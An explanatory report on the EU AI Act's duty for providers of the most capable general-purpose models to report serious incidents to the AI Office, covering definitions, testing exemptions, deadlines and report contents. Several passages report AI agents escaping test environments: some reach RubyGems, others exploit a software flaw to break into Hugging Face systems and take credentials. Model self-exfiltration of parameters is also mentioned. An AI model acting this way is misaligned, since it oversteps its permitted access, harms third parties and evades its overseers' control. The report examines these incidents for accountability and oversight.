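# Serious AI incident reporting to the EU AI Office and its links to EU crisis response

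## The reporting duty, the AI Office and the EU's crisis bodies

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules apply in stages. Most of the rules cover AI systems, meaning finished products such as a program that ranks job applicants. Chapter V covers the models these products are built on. It requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers. A serious incident is, roughly, one that leads to death, serious harm to health, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious damage to property or the environment.

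The EU also has bodies that manage large cyberattacks and political crises. They developed separately from the AI Act, but an AI incident serious enough to report may also concern them.

### Which models and which companies

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and can be built into many different products. The large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are typical examples. The chatbot is a system, and the model is the component that produces its text. The definition excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before bringing them to market.

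Because generality is hard to test, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a rule of thumb based on the amount of computation used in training. This is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations on decimal numbers. A model probably qualifies as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The threshold is only indicative, so a speech-transcription model that took 10^24 FLOP does not qualify, because it does only one narrow task. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

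The reporting duty applies only to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk as risk that comes with the highest capabilities and can affect the EU market at scale, through a model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Under Article 51, a model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. It also does so if the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts, that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

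Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the rule of thumb for classing a model as general-purpose. In July 2025, CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, put GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the systemic-risk class. The same companies' flagship models have since become more capable, so there is little doubt that they belong in that class too.

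A provider can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission, which it must do within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers allocate computing power in advance, so the two weeks can start before training ends. The provider may argue that its model falls short of the frontier, but it carries the burden of proof. The Commission does not accept safety measures as an argument, because it holds that a model with good safeguards still poses the risk they address. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the case, so a dispute about classification is no reason to hold back an incident report.

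The *provider* is the company, person or public body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether paid or free. Offering a model through a programming interface or as a download counts as placing it on the market. Providers can be based anywhere, but those outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it before placing a model on the market. The Act exempts open-source developers from some paperwork, but not for models with systemic risk, so providers that release such models openly still have the reporting duty. A company that adapts another firm's model becomes a provider only if its changes are significant.

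It is less clear whether the reporting duty covers incidents before release, such as an accident during testing. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with its large pre-training run, the long first phase in which it acquires its general abilities, and treats it as the same model whatever the provider does to it afterwards. Yet the Act's definition excludes prototypes that have not reached the market.

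### The duty in Article 55

Article 55(1) of the AI Act places four duties on providers of models with systemic risk, in addition to the documentation and copyright duties of all general-purpose providers. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a page on a legal reference site, reproduces the wording as it has stood since July 2026. Under point (c), providers must "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" any "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures". They report to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national competent authorities, the bodies that each member state names to apply the Act.

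Only point (c) is triggered by an event, while the neighbouring points deal with prevention. Point (a) requires model evaluations, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Point (b) requires the provider to assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, and point (d) requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

The duties still overlap. The AI Office reads point (c) as covering serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's parameters, because such a breach is relevant to the provider's risk assessment and security. Parameters are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model. The European Commission's guidelines also mention "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies out its own parameters.

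The article sets no deadline in days, no reporting form and no rule on what makes information "relevant". Providers and the AI Office fill these gaps using the guidelines and the Code of Practice, neither of which is binding.

### The AI Office

The Commission set up the AI Office in 2024. The office has no legal identity of its own. It is Directorate A of DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy, as the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) shows. The Act empowers the Commission to demand information from model providers, evaluate their models, order corrective measures and impose fines, and the Commission exercises these powers through the office.

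These powers are exclusive. A recital of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and Council regulation that amended the AI Act last July, confirms that only the Commission is competent for general-purpose models. A national authority may therefore receive an incident report but be unable to enforce the duty to report. The Omnibus also extended the AI Office's exclusive competence over AI systems to include, with exceptions, those that run on a model from the same corporate group. This helps with incidents because a single event will often involve both a chatbot and the model inside it.

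The European Commission's page on the AI Office lists more than 125 staff in six units. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140, including over 40 in the AI Safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. These totals include people who promote AI research and innovation, so the group that would handle an incident report is much smaller.

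The European Commission's job call foresees about 40 contract posts over 2027 to strengthen enforcement of the AI Act, mainly in the AI Safety unit and the Regulation and Compliance unit. The posts depend on the EU budget, and the first contracts last one year, with extensions up to six. The Omnibus, by contrast, calls on the Commission to provide enough permanent staff. One of the advertised profiles, the operations specialist, would sort incoming communications and flag missed deadlines, the kind of work that incident reports create. None of the four profiles mentions duty outside office hours. The call describes a regulator that builds cases, although a job advertisement is weak evidence of how an office works.

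### When the rules began to apply

Chapter V has applied since 2 August 2025, requiring providers of new models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. The Commission could not enforce this duty until 2 August 2026, when its powers to request information, evaluate models, require measures and impose fines took effect.

The guidelines state that the duties were binding during that year and that providers who are not fully compliant on 2 August 2026 face fines. It is unclear whether the Commission would treat a provider's failure to send a report due in, say, March 2026 as a breach that continues after August.

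Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, a date also given in the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission applies this extension throughout a model's lifecycle, in which it includes later development by the same provider. On this reading, a version updated in 2026 could still benefit from the later deadline if it uses the same pre-training run as a model already on the market in July 2025.

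The Omnibus postponed the duties on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or medical devices, to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It did not change the dates for general-purpose models. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a briefing for businesses, confirms that the power to fine providers of these models has applied since 2 August 2026.

### The Code of Practice

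Independent experts drafted the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters cover all general-purpose models, while its Safety and Security chapter covers only models with systemic risk and explains how their providers can comply with Article 55. That chapter replaces Article 55's "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines for reporting incidents, including two days in cases that affect critical infrastructure, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Under the same chapter, a serious incident, or a near miss that shows a systemic risk is real, can oblige the provider to review its safety framework early.

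The Commission and the AI Board, in which the member states sit, have confirmed the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. However, adhering to the Code does not give signatories a "presumption of conformity", under which regulators would take adherence as compliance with the law. CSET wrote in 2025 that it would, but the Commission's guidelines reserve that presumption for harmonised standards, the technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, and describe the Code as a temporary tool until such standards exist. The European Parliament and Council repeated in the Omnibus that codes grant no presumption. They also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act, a step that would have given it general validity across the EU.

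Providers have the same duty to report whether or not they sign the Code, but signing has practical advantages. The Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the Code, and it may reduce a fine in view of commitments they have carried out. Other providers must find their own way to show that they comply, for instance by comparing their measures with the Code's point by point, and can expect more requests for information.

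The Code's official web page, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The list does not show which of the 21 signed that chapter, and some had no need to, because it is optional for companies that neither develop models with systemic risk nor intend to, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. It is fairly clear that the large developers on the list signed it, since the page records no opt-out for any of them and a provider that opts out of a chapter loses that chapter's benefits. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and it is not on the list. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the largest Chinese developers, are not on it either.

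### Three levels of crisis work

The EU organises its response to large cyber incidents at three levels, which the Cyber Blueprint, a Council recommendation of 2025, sets out.

- **Technical:** the CSIRTs network connects the national teams that receive reports of cybersecurity incidents and help the victims.
- **Operational:** EU-CyCLONe, a network of national cyber crisis authorities, coordinates the handling of large-scale incidents and prepares the ground for political decisions.
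- **Political:** the Council of the EU, where national ministers meet, coordinates through the integrated political crisis response arrangements (IPCR), which its rotating presidency runs.

Suppose malicious software shuts down hospitals in five countries. The CSIRTs would exchange samples of the code and advice on removing it. The authorities in EU-CyCLONe would compare the damage across countries and work out options, and ministers would decide what the governments do together and what they tell the public. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, supports the CSIRTs network and EU-CyCLONe.

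A provider's report under Article 55(1)(c) goes to the AI Office, and perhaps to national authorities for the AI Act, rather than to any of these bodies. Those national authorities need not be the ones that sit in the cyber networks. Article 55 does not provide for passing the report on, and it places what the provider sends under the Act's confidentiality rules. The two cyber networks deal with disruption to computer networks and the services that depend on them, but a serious AI incident might not disrupt any network, for example if a model helped someone make a poison. The IPCR can cover any kind of crisis, but somebody must first bring the event to the Council. The people who would coordinate an emergency may therefore not know that the regulator has received a report.

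## Deciding whether an event must be reported

When something goes wrong with a model, its provider is the first to judge whether the event must be reported to the AI Office. No authority sorts events beforehand, and the office may not know that one occurred. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that companies currently decide what to disclose after an AI breakout, as well as when and how.

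Under the AI Act, a provider must report an event if it led to a harm on the Act's list, the provider's model was a cause, and the Act applied to the model at the time. Each condition is open to argument, and the incidents of 2026 have raised questions about all three.

### The definition

Under Article 3(49), an incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" one of these outcomes:

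- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption in the running of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations in EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act does not define "incident", "serious" or "irreversible". *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, an academic article on the rules for high-risk systems, questions how anyone could uniformly apply a threshold that depends on these terms.

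The Commission's most detailed explanation of the terms is in its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*. Article 73 sets the parallel duty for providers of high-risk AI systems, who report to national authorities. The Commission published the draft in September 2025 and invited comments until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). At the end of May 2026, that page still offered only the draft. The Omnibus has since postponed the duties on high-risk systems, which probably made a final version less urgent.

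The Commission says its draft does not cover Article 55. The draft is still useful for interpreting that article, because the reporting duties in Articles 55 and 73 both depend on Article 3(49), and it would be odd for the same words to have two meanings in one law. But some of the draft's explanations rest on the wording of Article 73 and do not apply to Article 55. The duties also differ in purpose, since Article 73 is meant to warn national authorities about faulty products, while Article 55 concerns EU-wide risks.

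### Whether a listed harm occurred

Almost any failure can be an "incident or malfunctioning". The draft's examples include misclassifications, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour, so an AI agent (a model that acts on its own through software tools) that leaves its test environment easily qualifies. The outcome requirement is harder to meet, because "leads to" means that one of the listed harms must actually have happened. The OECD, whose terminology the Commission cites in the draft, calls an event with actual harm an incident and an event with only potential harm a hazard. A hazard does not meet the definition in Article 3(49).

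**Death and health.** Any death counts, but harm to health must be serious, even if it affects only one person. The Commission's list of serious harms, adapted from guidance on medical devices, includes life-threatening injuries, hospital stays, temporary or permanent impairment of a bodily function, and psychological illness that keeps someone from significant daily activities. For a chatbot provider, psychological illness may be the most relevant entry, although it would be hard to show that conversations with the chatbot caused it.

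**Disruption of critical infrastructure** is the narrowest of the four outcomes because it must be both serious and irreversible. Critical infrastructure means the assets, networks and systems that an essential service needs. Under the draft, a disruption is serious if, for example, it threatens lives, destroys key infrastructure or disrupts social and economic activity. It is irreversible if, for example, physical infrastructure has to be rebuilt, essential records are permanently lost, or a power substation is out of action and would take years to replace.

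Malicious software that shuts down hospitals in five countries would not meet this part of the definition if the hospitals restored their systems from backups within a week, because the disruption would be serious but reversible. It would meet the definition if the hospitals permanently lost patient records. A patient's death during the shutdown would count separately, under the first outcome listed in the definition.

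NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity law for important sectors, has a lower threshold because it covers incidents that are merely capable of causing severe operational disruption. The hospitals could therefore have to report an event that the model's provider does not have to report. The Commission advises providers of high-risk systems to send an initial report if they cannot yet tell whether damage is irreversible. That advice concerns reports under Article 73, but a model provider faces the same uncertainty and could sensibly do the same.

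**Fundamental rights.** The Act does not use the word "serious" for this outcome, so a literal reading could cover a single unlawful use of one person's data. The Commission's draft would count only breaches that significantly interfere with rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights on a large scale. Its examples are a recruitment system that excludes people by ethnicity or gender, a credit-scoring system that excludes people with certain names, and a biometric system that often misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds. The Commission reasons that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action. The limit makes administrative sense, but the Act does not include the condition about scale, and a court could reject it.

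**Property and the environment.** Under the draft, damage to property is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose. The repair cost should exceed 5% of the purchase price, but it is not decisive. For the environment, the Commission relies on other EU laws, which consider the extent, duration and reversibility of the damage. The property test suits machines and buildings better than computer systems. An owner can still use a database after an intruder copies it, and a stolen password has no clear purchase price.

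The definition therefore excludes much of what worries people about AI agents. It does not cover near misses, such as an agent that tries to enter a power company's network and fails. It also does not cover an agent that escapes from its test environment and harms nobody, or a brief intrusion into another company's computers that causes none of the four harms. Under the Code, a near miss can trigger a review of a safety framework, but that is a separate duty.

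The RubyGems incident shows how uncertain the reporting threshold is. In May 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, an online library of software packages. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had sent no formal incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, says the AI Act required one. Euractiv notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be. On the definition alone, Euractiv's caution is justified, because the models could have reached an outside service without anyone suffering a listed harm.

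The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is a closer case. During an internal test, OpenAI's agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox*, they gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and some service credentials, and Hugging Face was at first checking whether partner or customer data was affected. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents and found no effect on customers' other models or datasets.

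Nobody died, and these accounts do not describe any lasting loss of an essential service. The event could more plausibly be reportable for serious harm to property or a breach of data protection law, though neither is certain. Harm to property depends on how badly the compromised servers were damaged, while a data protection breach depends on whether the datasets held personal data and, if the Commission applied its draft to models, on the scale of the breach.

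### Whether the model caused the harm

Article 3(49) covers incidents involving an AI *system*, but Article 55 binds providers of *models*. On a strict reading, a model provider could argue that its model was only a component and that whoever built the system around it was responsible for reporting the incident.

This reading is weak, because it would leave few incidents for the reporting duty in Article 55 to cover. Recital 115, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, also envisages a report when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". Recitals are not binding, but courts use them to interpret the articles. The gap is also smaller in practice, because a model cannot do things like send a message or attack a server without software that runs it and connects it to tools. A model together with that software is very likely an AI system, even inside a laboratory.

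Under the Code of Practice's reporting commitment, the practical question is whether the signatory's model was involved in the incident, regardless of who built the system around it. The Code's Safety and Security chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies only to models. But signatories agree that their risk assessments should take account of the surrounding system, including other software into which a developer may integrate the model. They also agree to interpret the chapter in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk.

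A provider may still struggle to find out about an incident. If another company builds a medical chatbot on the model, that company and its customers will see the harm first. Signatories recognise in the chapter that they need to cooperate with such companies. They also recognise that the relevant information is often scattered and may have been overwritten by the time they learn of the event, so they agree to start keeping records before anything goes wrong.

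The phrase "directly or indirectly" makes the causal link easier to establish. Under the Commission's draft, an incident counts as a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it, even if a person's decision came in between. The draft's examples include a system that misreads a medical image and leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment.

The same test could cover a model that helps a criminal write malicious software, even if the provider shows that the criminal could have found similar code elsewhere. This is because the test concerns the harm as it actually happened. The provider might have a better objection under the draft's other limit, which excludes harm from wrong and unexpected use of a system. But it is hard to call crime an unexpected use of a general-purpose model, since the Code has its signatories assess such risks in advance.

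An agent that breaks into a company on its own initiative is a different problem, because no user misused it. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* criticises the draft for assuming a single system, a single failure and a simple link between cause and effect, when several AI systems may interact and cause harm in stages. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how the Hugging Face attack already involved agents built on two models. Both models belonged to OpenAI, so the company could not blame anyone else.

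When agents from several providers are involved in an incident, each provider could argue that the harm would have happened without its own model. If each agent could have caused the harm alone, no model would count as a cause under the Commission's test, even though the agents together caused the harm.

Article 55 also does not specify how sure a provider must be that its model caused an incident before reporting it. Article 73, by contrast, requires providers of high-risk systems to report when a causal link is reasonably likely. A model provider could claim that it was waiting for proof, but this fits badly with Article 55's requirement to report "without undue delay".

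### Cybersecurity breaches

The Code and the AI Office both treat serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable, but this is difficult to reconcile with Article 3(49). If thieves copy a model's parameters, nobody is hurt, no service stops, and the provider's property remains usable because it still has its own copy. Any harm may come only months later, if someone uses the stolen model for an attack.

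The Commission's best argument is probably that Article 55 covers "relevant information" about serious incidents, not just the incidents themselves, and that a theft is relevant to the incidents it makes more likely. But the phrase seems to apply only once an incident has occurred. Article 55's separate point on cybersecurity contains no duty to report.

The category probably goes beyond Article 3(49), at least when a theft has not yet led to harm. Signatories to the Code have committed to reporting such breaches anyway. A provider that has not signed, such as Meta, could argue that the law does not require it to report them, but this would be risky because the Commission will enforce its own reading until a court rejects it.

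The examples of parameter theft and of models that copy themselves out concern the provider's own security, so a test escape that leads to an attack on another company fits them less well. But according to Mondaq, the agents at OpenAI first exploited a previously unknown flaw in a software utility and moved through the company's internal research systems to reach a machine with internet access. OpenAI could therefore count the event as a serious breach of its own infrastructure, whatever happened at Hugging Face. This may be a firmer basis for reporting the incident under the Code than any of the four harms.

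### Whether the Act applies to tests

Article 2(8) excludes from the AI Act "any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems and models before they reach the market or enter service. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that several lawyers think the Act does not cover test escapes because its exemption puts testing beyond the AI Office's reach. The wording supports this view, since the exemption depends on what the provider is doing and when, and has no exception for tests that go wrong. The paragraph containing the exemption also requires researchers to follow other EU law, which suggests that lawmakers expected other rules to deal with laboratory accidents.

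Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts disagree on how the AI Office can use its powers while a provider is still testing a model. He describes the Act as product legislation, built on concepts such as placing a product on the market, which a company normally does on purpose. An escaped agent reaches the outside world without anyone offering it to customers.

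The exception for real-world testing is a poor fit for an agent that breaks out of a simulated environment. Article 3(57) defines such testing as temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. This describes a planned trial, for example of a recruitment tool with real applicants. An escaped agent may be acting in the real world, but its developer did not set up a real-world test.

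The Commission disagrees with the lawyers. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on the dispute in October, after the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their incidents. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, an Italian article based on that report, quotes an unnamed Commission official as saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official gave Hugging Face as an example.

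The official's remark makes some sense. The exemption lets companies experiment before their products can affect the public, and that reason no longer applies once an agent is inside another company's servers. But the Act does not say that the exemption ends when a test affects the EU market. The remark is also hard to reconcile with what the Commission told Soares in September, that duties on advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model". If so, they would apply during tests too, whether or not anything escaped.

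The text supports the lifecycle argument better than the official's. A provider may have to notify the Commission of a model before training ends, so at least one duty for providers of models with systemic risk begins before release. Recital 115 also mentions incidents caused by a model's development. However, neither point overrides the exemption in Article 2(8), and lawyers can reply that notification is paperwork about a planned product, while the exemption protects the activity of testing.

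Even if the Commission is right about scope, an escape could affect the EU market, and so fall within the Act, without causing any of the listed harms that would make it a serious incident. An agent that attacked only an Australian government website would be outside the Act under the official's test, however much damage it did, unless the effects reached the EU.

Bastians and Herbosch (2026) take a position between the two sides in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an article for the legal website Lawfare. They hold that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. This incident could differ from later ones partly because of the models involved. According to Arnold and Llerena, the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful model that OpenAI had not released. The exemption for testing before release ends once a model is on the market, so if GPT-5.6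 Sol was already on the EU market in July, the exemption no longer covered testing it.

This argument is stronger than the official's because it relies on the wording of Article 2(8) and needs no extra condition. The Commission's guidelines treat later versions built on the same pre-training run as one model, so OpenAI would have little room to argue that it was testing a special version with some safety filters switched off. The weak point is again the harm, because an incident involving a model on the market must be reported only if it had one of the four outcomes or if the breach category applies. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, a post on a training company's website, Hennis (2026) doubts that OpenAI had to report at all.

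By the same argument, an incident could easily fall outside the Act. If the same agents had run only on the unreleased model, the exemption would have been much harder to overcome, although the effect on Hugging Face would have been the same. Developers test their newest and most capable models before release, so the exemption may apply when an escape is most dangerous.

However, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that models never released to the public may still fall under the Act. Recital 97 supports this. It exempts a developer's own model when the developer uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. An unreleased model that writes the code for a company's commercial products might not qualify. Testing the same model for dangerous abilities would more likely remain exempt,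 so a developer may have to establish what its model was doing when the incident happened.

Researchers who publish their models also lose the AI Act's research exemption, no later than the day they upload the parameters. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that scientists who share their work on platforms such as GitHub or Hugging Face can come under the Act, even though lawmakers did not want to regulate research.

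### Deciding in doubt

A provider that is unsure can report without conceding any of these points. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the Commission repeats this in its separate reporting template for models with systemic risk, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. However, reporting draws the AI Office's attention and may lead to questions about the provider's other tests. A provider that does not report risks a fine if the Commission later learns of the event and a court accepts the Commission's reading of the Act. No court has yet ruled on these questions, and by the time of Hardwareluxx's report the Commission had not found that either OpenAI or Anthropic had broken the law.

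## Writing and sending the report on time

Signatories of the Code of Practice follow Commitment 9 of its Safety and Security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces. The commitment's four measures cover finding incidents, the contents of a report, deadlines and record keeping. Signatories also promise to devote resources to this work according to the severity of the incident and the degree of their model's involvement.

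Signatories have promised to track incidents throughout a model's lifecycle, during development as well as after release, although the dispute over the testing exemption also applies here.

### Finding incidents

Measure 9.1 starts from the methods signatories use to monitor their models after release. In July 2026, the AI Office told signatories that this monitoring can include analysing how people use a model, according to the German article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. Signatories also review police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases.

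Signatories also help outsiders report incidents to the provider or directly to the authorities. These outsiders include users and companies that adapt the model or build products on it. Signatories do this by telling outsiders about direct reporting channels "if available", so the measure does not clearly oblige a provider to create one.

Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes the channels the Commission has opened. People who work with a model provider can send the AI Office anonymous tips in any EU language. Companies that build on a provider's model can file a complaint if they suspect the provider has breached its duties, which the European Commission says include reporting serious incidents. The public complaints tool does not cover model providers' duties, so an injured user who neither works with the provider nor builds on its model has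 no dedicated way to complain to the AI Office that the provider failed to report.

Measure 9.1 is better suited to finding harm outside the company than accidents inside it. If an agent leaves its test environment, newspapers and users will probably not notice until it has harmed someone, so the provider depends on its own logs and alerts, and on staff willing to report the escape. The chapter's separate commitment on responsibilities treats active internal reporting channels and a ban on retaliation as signs of a healthy risk culture.

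That commitment also makes the people who manage a model's risks responsible for responding to serious incidents. In the arrangement the chapter presumes to be adequate, these are executives who also run research or product development, so the same executive may have to handle a report and keep a launch on schedule. To balance this, another executive with no such business role supports and monitors the process. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis with a checklist for providers, found that this division of responsibilities needed clarification more than any other part of the commitment.

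There is little public evidence of how companies have prepared. In a late 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. OpenAI told the institute that it had formal response plans, escalation thresholds and on-call staff. The Chinese developer Z.ai claimed to have a round-the-clock duty roster and a protocol for contacting government agencies within 24 hours. The survey predates enforcement, and a company can have a good internal procedure without publishing it.

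### The contents of a report

Measure 9.2 lists nine items that signatories track, document and report:

1. the start and end dates of the incident, or the best estimate of them
2. the harm, and the person or group that suffered it
3. the chain of events that led to the incident, directly or indirectly
4. the model involved
5. the available material that shows the model's involvement
6. what the provider has done or intends to do in response
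7. what, if anything, the provider recommends that the authorities do
8. a root cause analysis, which covers the model's outputs that led to the incident, the inputs and other factors behind them, and any safeguards that failed or that someone got around
9. any patterns from monitoring that the provider can reasonably connect to the incident, such as data on near misses

The initial report contains the first seven items. The root cause analysis and the patterns can follow later, because they usually take longer to establish.

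The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* describes fields that match the information required under Commitment 9. The Commission issued the template in PDF and Word formats and said it would make reporting more consistent, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025).

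Several fields in the report need more thought than their short descriptions suggest. The model's name is rarely specific enough, because a provider may run many versions with different tools and safeguards, and the chapter's glossary counts these as versions of one model. A useful report therefore includes which version was running and which safeguards were on. In the recommendations field, the provider can suggest that the authorities warn others, for instance about a flaw that its agents exploited. Commitment 9 does not oblige the provider to warn anyone else itself.

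The field on patterns can be used to tell the AI Office about near misses. A near miss is not reportable on its own, but if an agent fails to break into three companies and then succeeds with a fourth, the report on the successful break-in should mention the three failed attempts.

Signatories report to the best of their knowledge and note what they do not yet know. The level of detail depends on the severity of the incident. Signatories can redact information only as far as other EU law requires, for example to protect a victim's personal data.

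The nine items do not include the date on which the provider learned of its model's involvement, even though the deadlines run from that date. act legal, which lists the same nine items, also points out that the template has no clear field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. The European Commission's earlier draft template for high-risk systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has separate fields for the date of the incident, the date of its detection and the date on which the company knew it was reportable, and a box for the type of report. A model provider can easily add the missing details to its description of events, and it has good reason to, since they prove that it reported on time.

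When it published the template, the Commission repeated its assurance that a report is no admission of wrongdoing, but this assurance has limits. act legal compares it with the rules on personal data breaches, under which a notification does not automatically lead to a penalty, and leaves open whether it will hold in practice. Under the assurance, the AI Office should not treat the act of reporting as a confession, but it is not bound to ignore what the report contains. A list of failed safeguards may be the best available evidence that the provider neglected its other duties. A provider's lawyers will therefore want to read the report before it is sent, which takes time.

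### The deadlines

Measure 9.3 sets a deadline for the initial report according to what the model's involvement led to.

| Event or stage | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or self-exfiltration of a model's parameters | 5 days after awareness of involvement |
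| Death of a person | 10 days after awareness of involvement |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days after awareness of involvement |
| Updates while the incident is unresolved | At least every 4 weeks after the initial report |
| Final report | 60 days after the incident is resolved |

The five-day category is broad. The chapter's glossary defines exfiltration as "access or transfer", so an incident may qualify when an intruder reaches the parameters in secure storage, even if the intruder does not copy them. Measure 9.3 also names cyberattacks and does not limit them to attacks on the provider, so the wording covers a signatory's agents breaking into another company.

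The period for the initial report starts when the provider learns that its model was involved, not when the incident happens or when the provider first hears about the harm. Suppose a patient dies on 3 May after following a medical chatbot's advice. The provider of the underlying model reads about the death on 10 May but learns only on 20 May that the chatbot ran on its model. Its report is due by 30 May. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system would have to count from 10 May at the latest, because those deadlines run from awareness of the incident itself.

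The Code's approach is fair to model providers, who often do not know which products use their models, but it also rewards a provider that is slow to find out about an incident. Measure 9.1 is the main safeguard against this, because a provider that has promised to monitor the news cannot easily claim that it missed a widely reported death linked to a product built on its model.

Signatories report when they establish that their model caused the harm, or when they "suspect with reasonable likelihood" that it did. This wording applies to all four deadlines for initial reports. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) paraphrases it as "reasonably suspected" when describing the two-day deadline. The Code gives no percentage for the likelihood, and the phrase most naturally means that the provider has concrete grounds for suspicion but not necessarily proof.

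For example, it should be enough if investigators find malicious code on a company's servers and the provider's logs show that a user generated very similar code a few days earlier. A news report that said the attackers "used AI" but named no model would not be enough, though it would be a reason for the provider to search its logs.

This lower standard of proof applies only to the causal link, not to whether damage to a power grid is irreversible. If a provider is unsure whether it is, reporting within two days is safer.

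The wording also causes a small problem when a provider learns that its model was involved before it suspects that the model contributed to the harm. For example, a provider may know on the first day that its model was running in a hospital, but find signs only three weeks later that the model contributed to a death there. On a literal reading, the ten days would be over before the provider had anything to report. It makes more sense to start the period once the provider has both pieces of information, but a provider that relies on this reading should keep a record of why it did not suspect its model earlier.

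The reporting deadlines very likely include weekends, because the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) gives signatories five "business days" to share a new safety framework with the AI Office but uses only "days" in its measure on incidents. The deadlines apply "save in exceptional circumstances", which the Code does not explain. An attack that disables the provider's own systems might qualify, but a shortage of staff over a holiday should not.

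If several similar incidents occur within the reporting period, a signatory can cover them in the report on the first incident, as long as it meets that incident's deadline. This would suit a case in which a group of agents attacks several companies in one night.

An incident is resolved once the provider has adopted measures to repair the harm, "if possible", and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks, so some of the danger can remain after resolution. The final report has no deadline while the incident is unresolved. During that time, the provider must send updates every four weeks, but it has to include the root cause analysis only when it is available.

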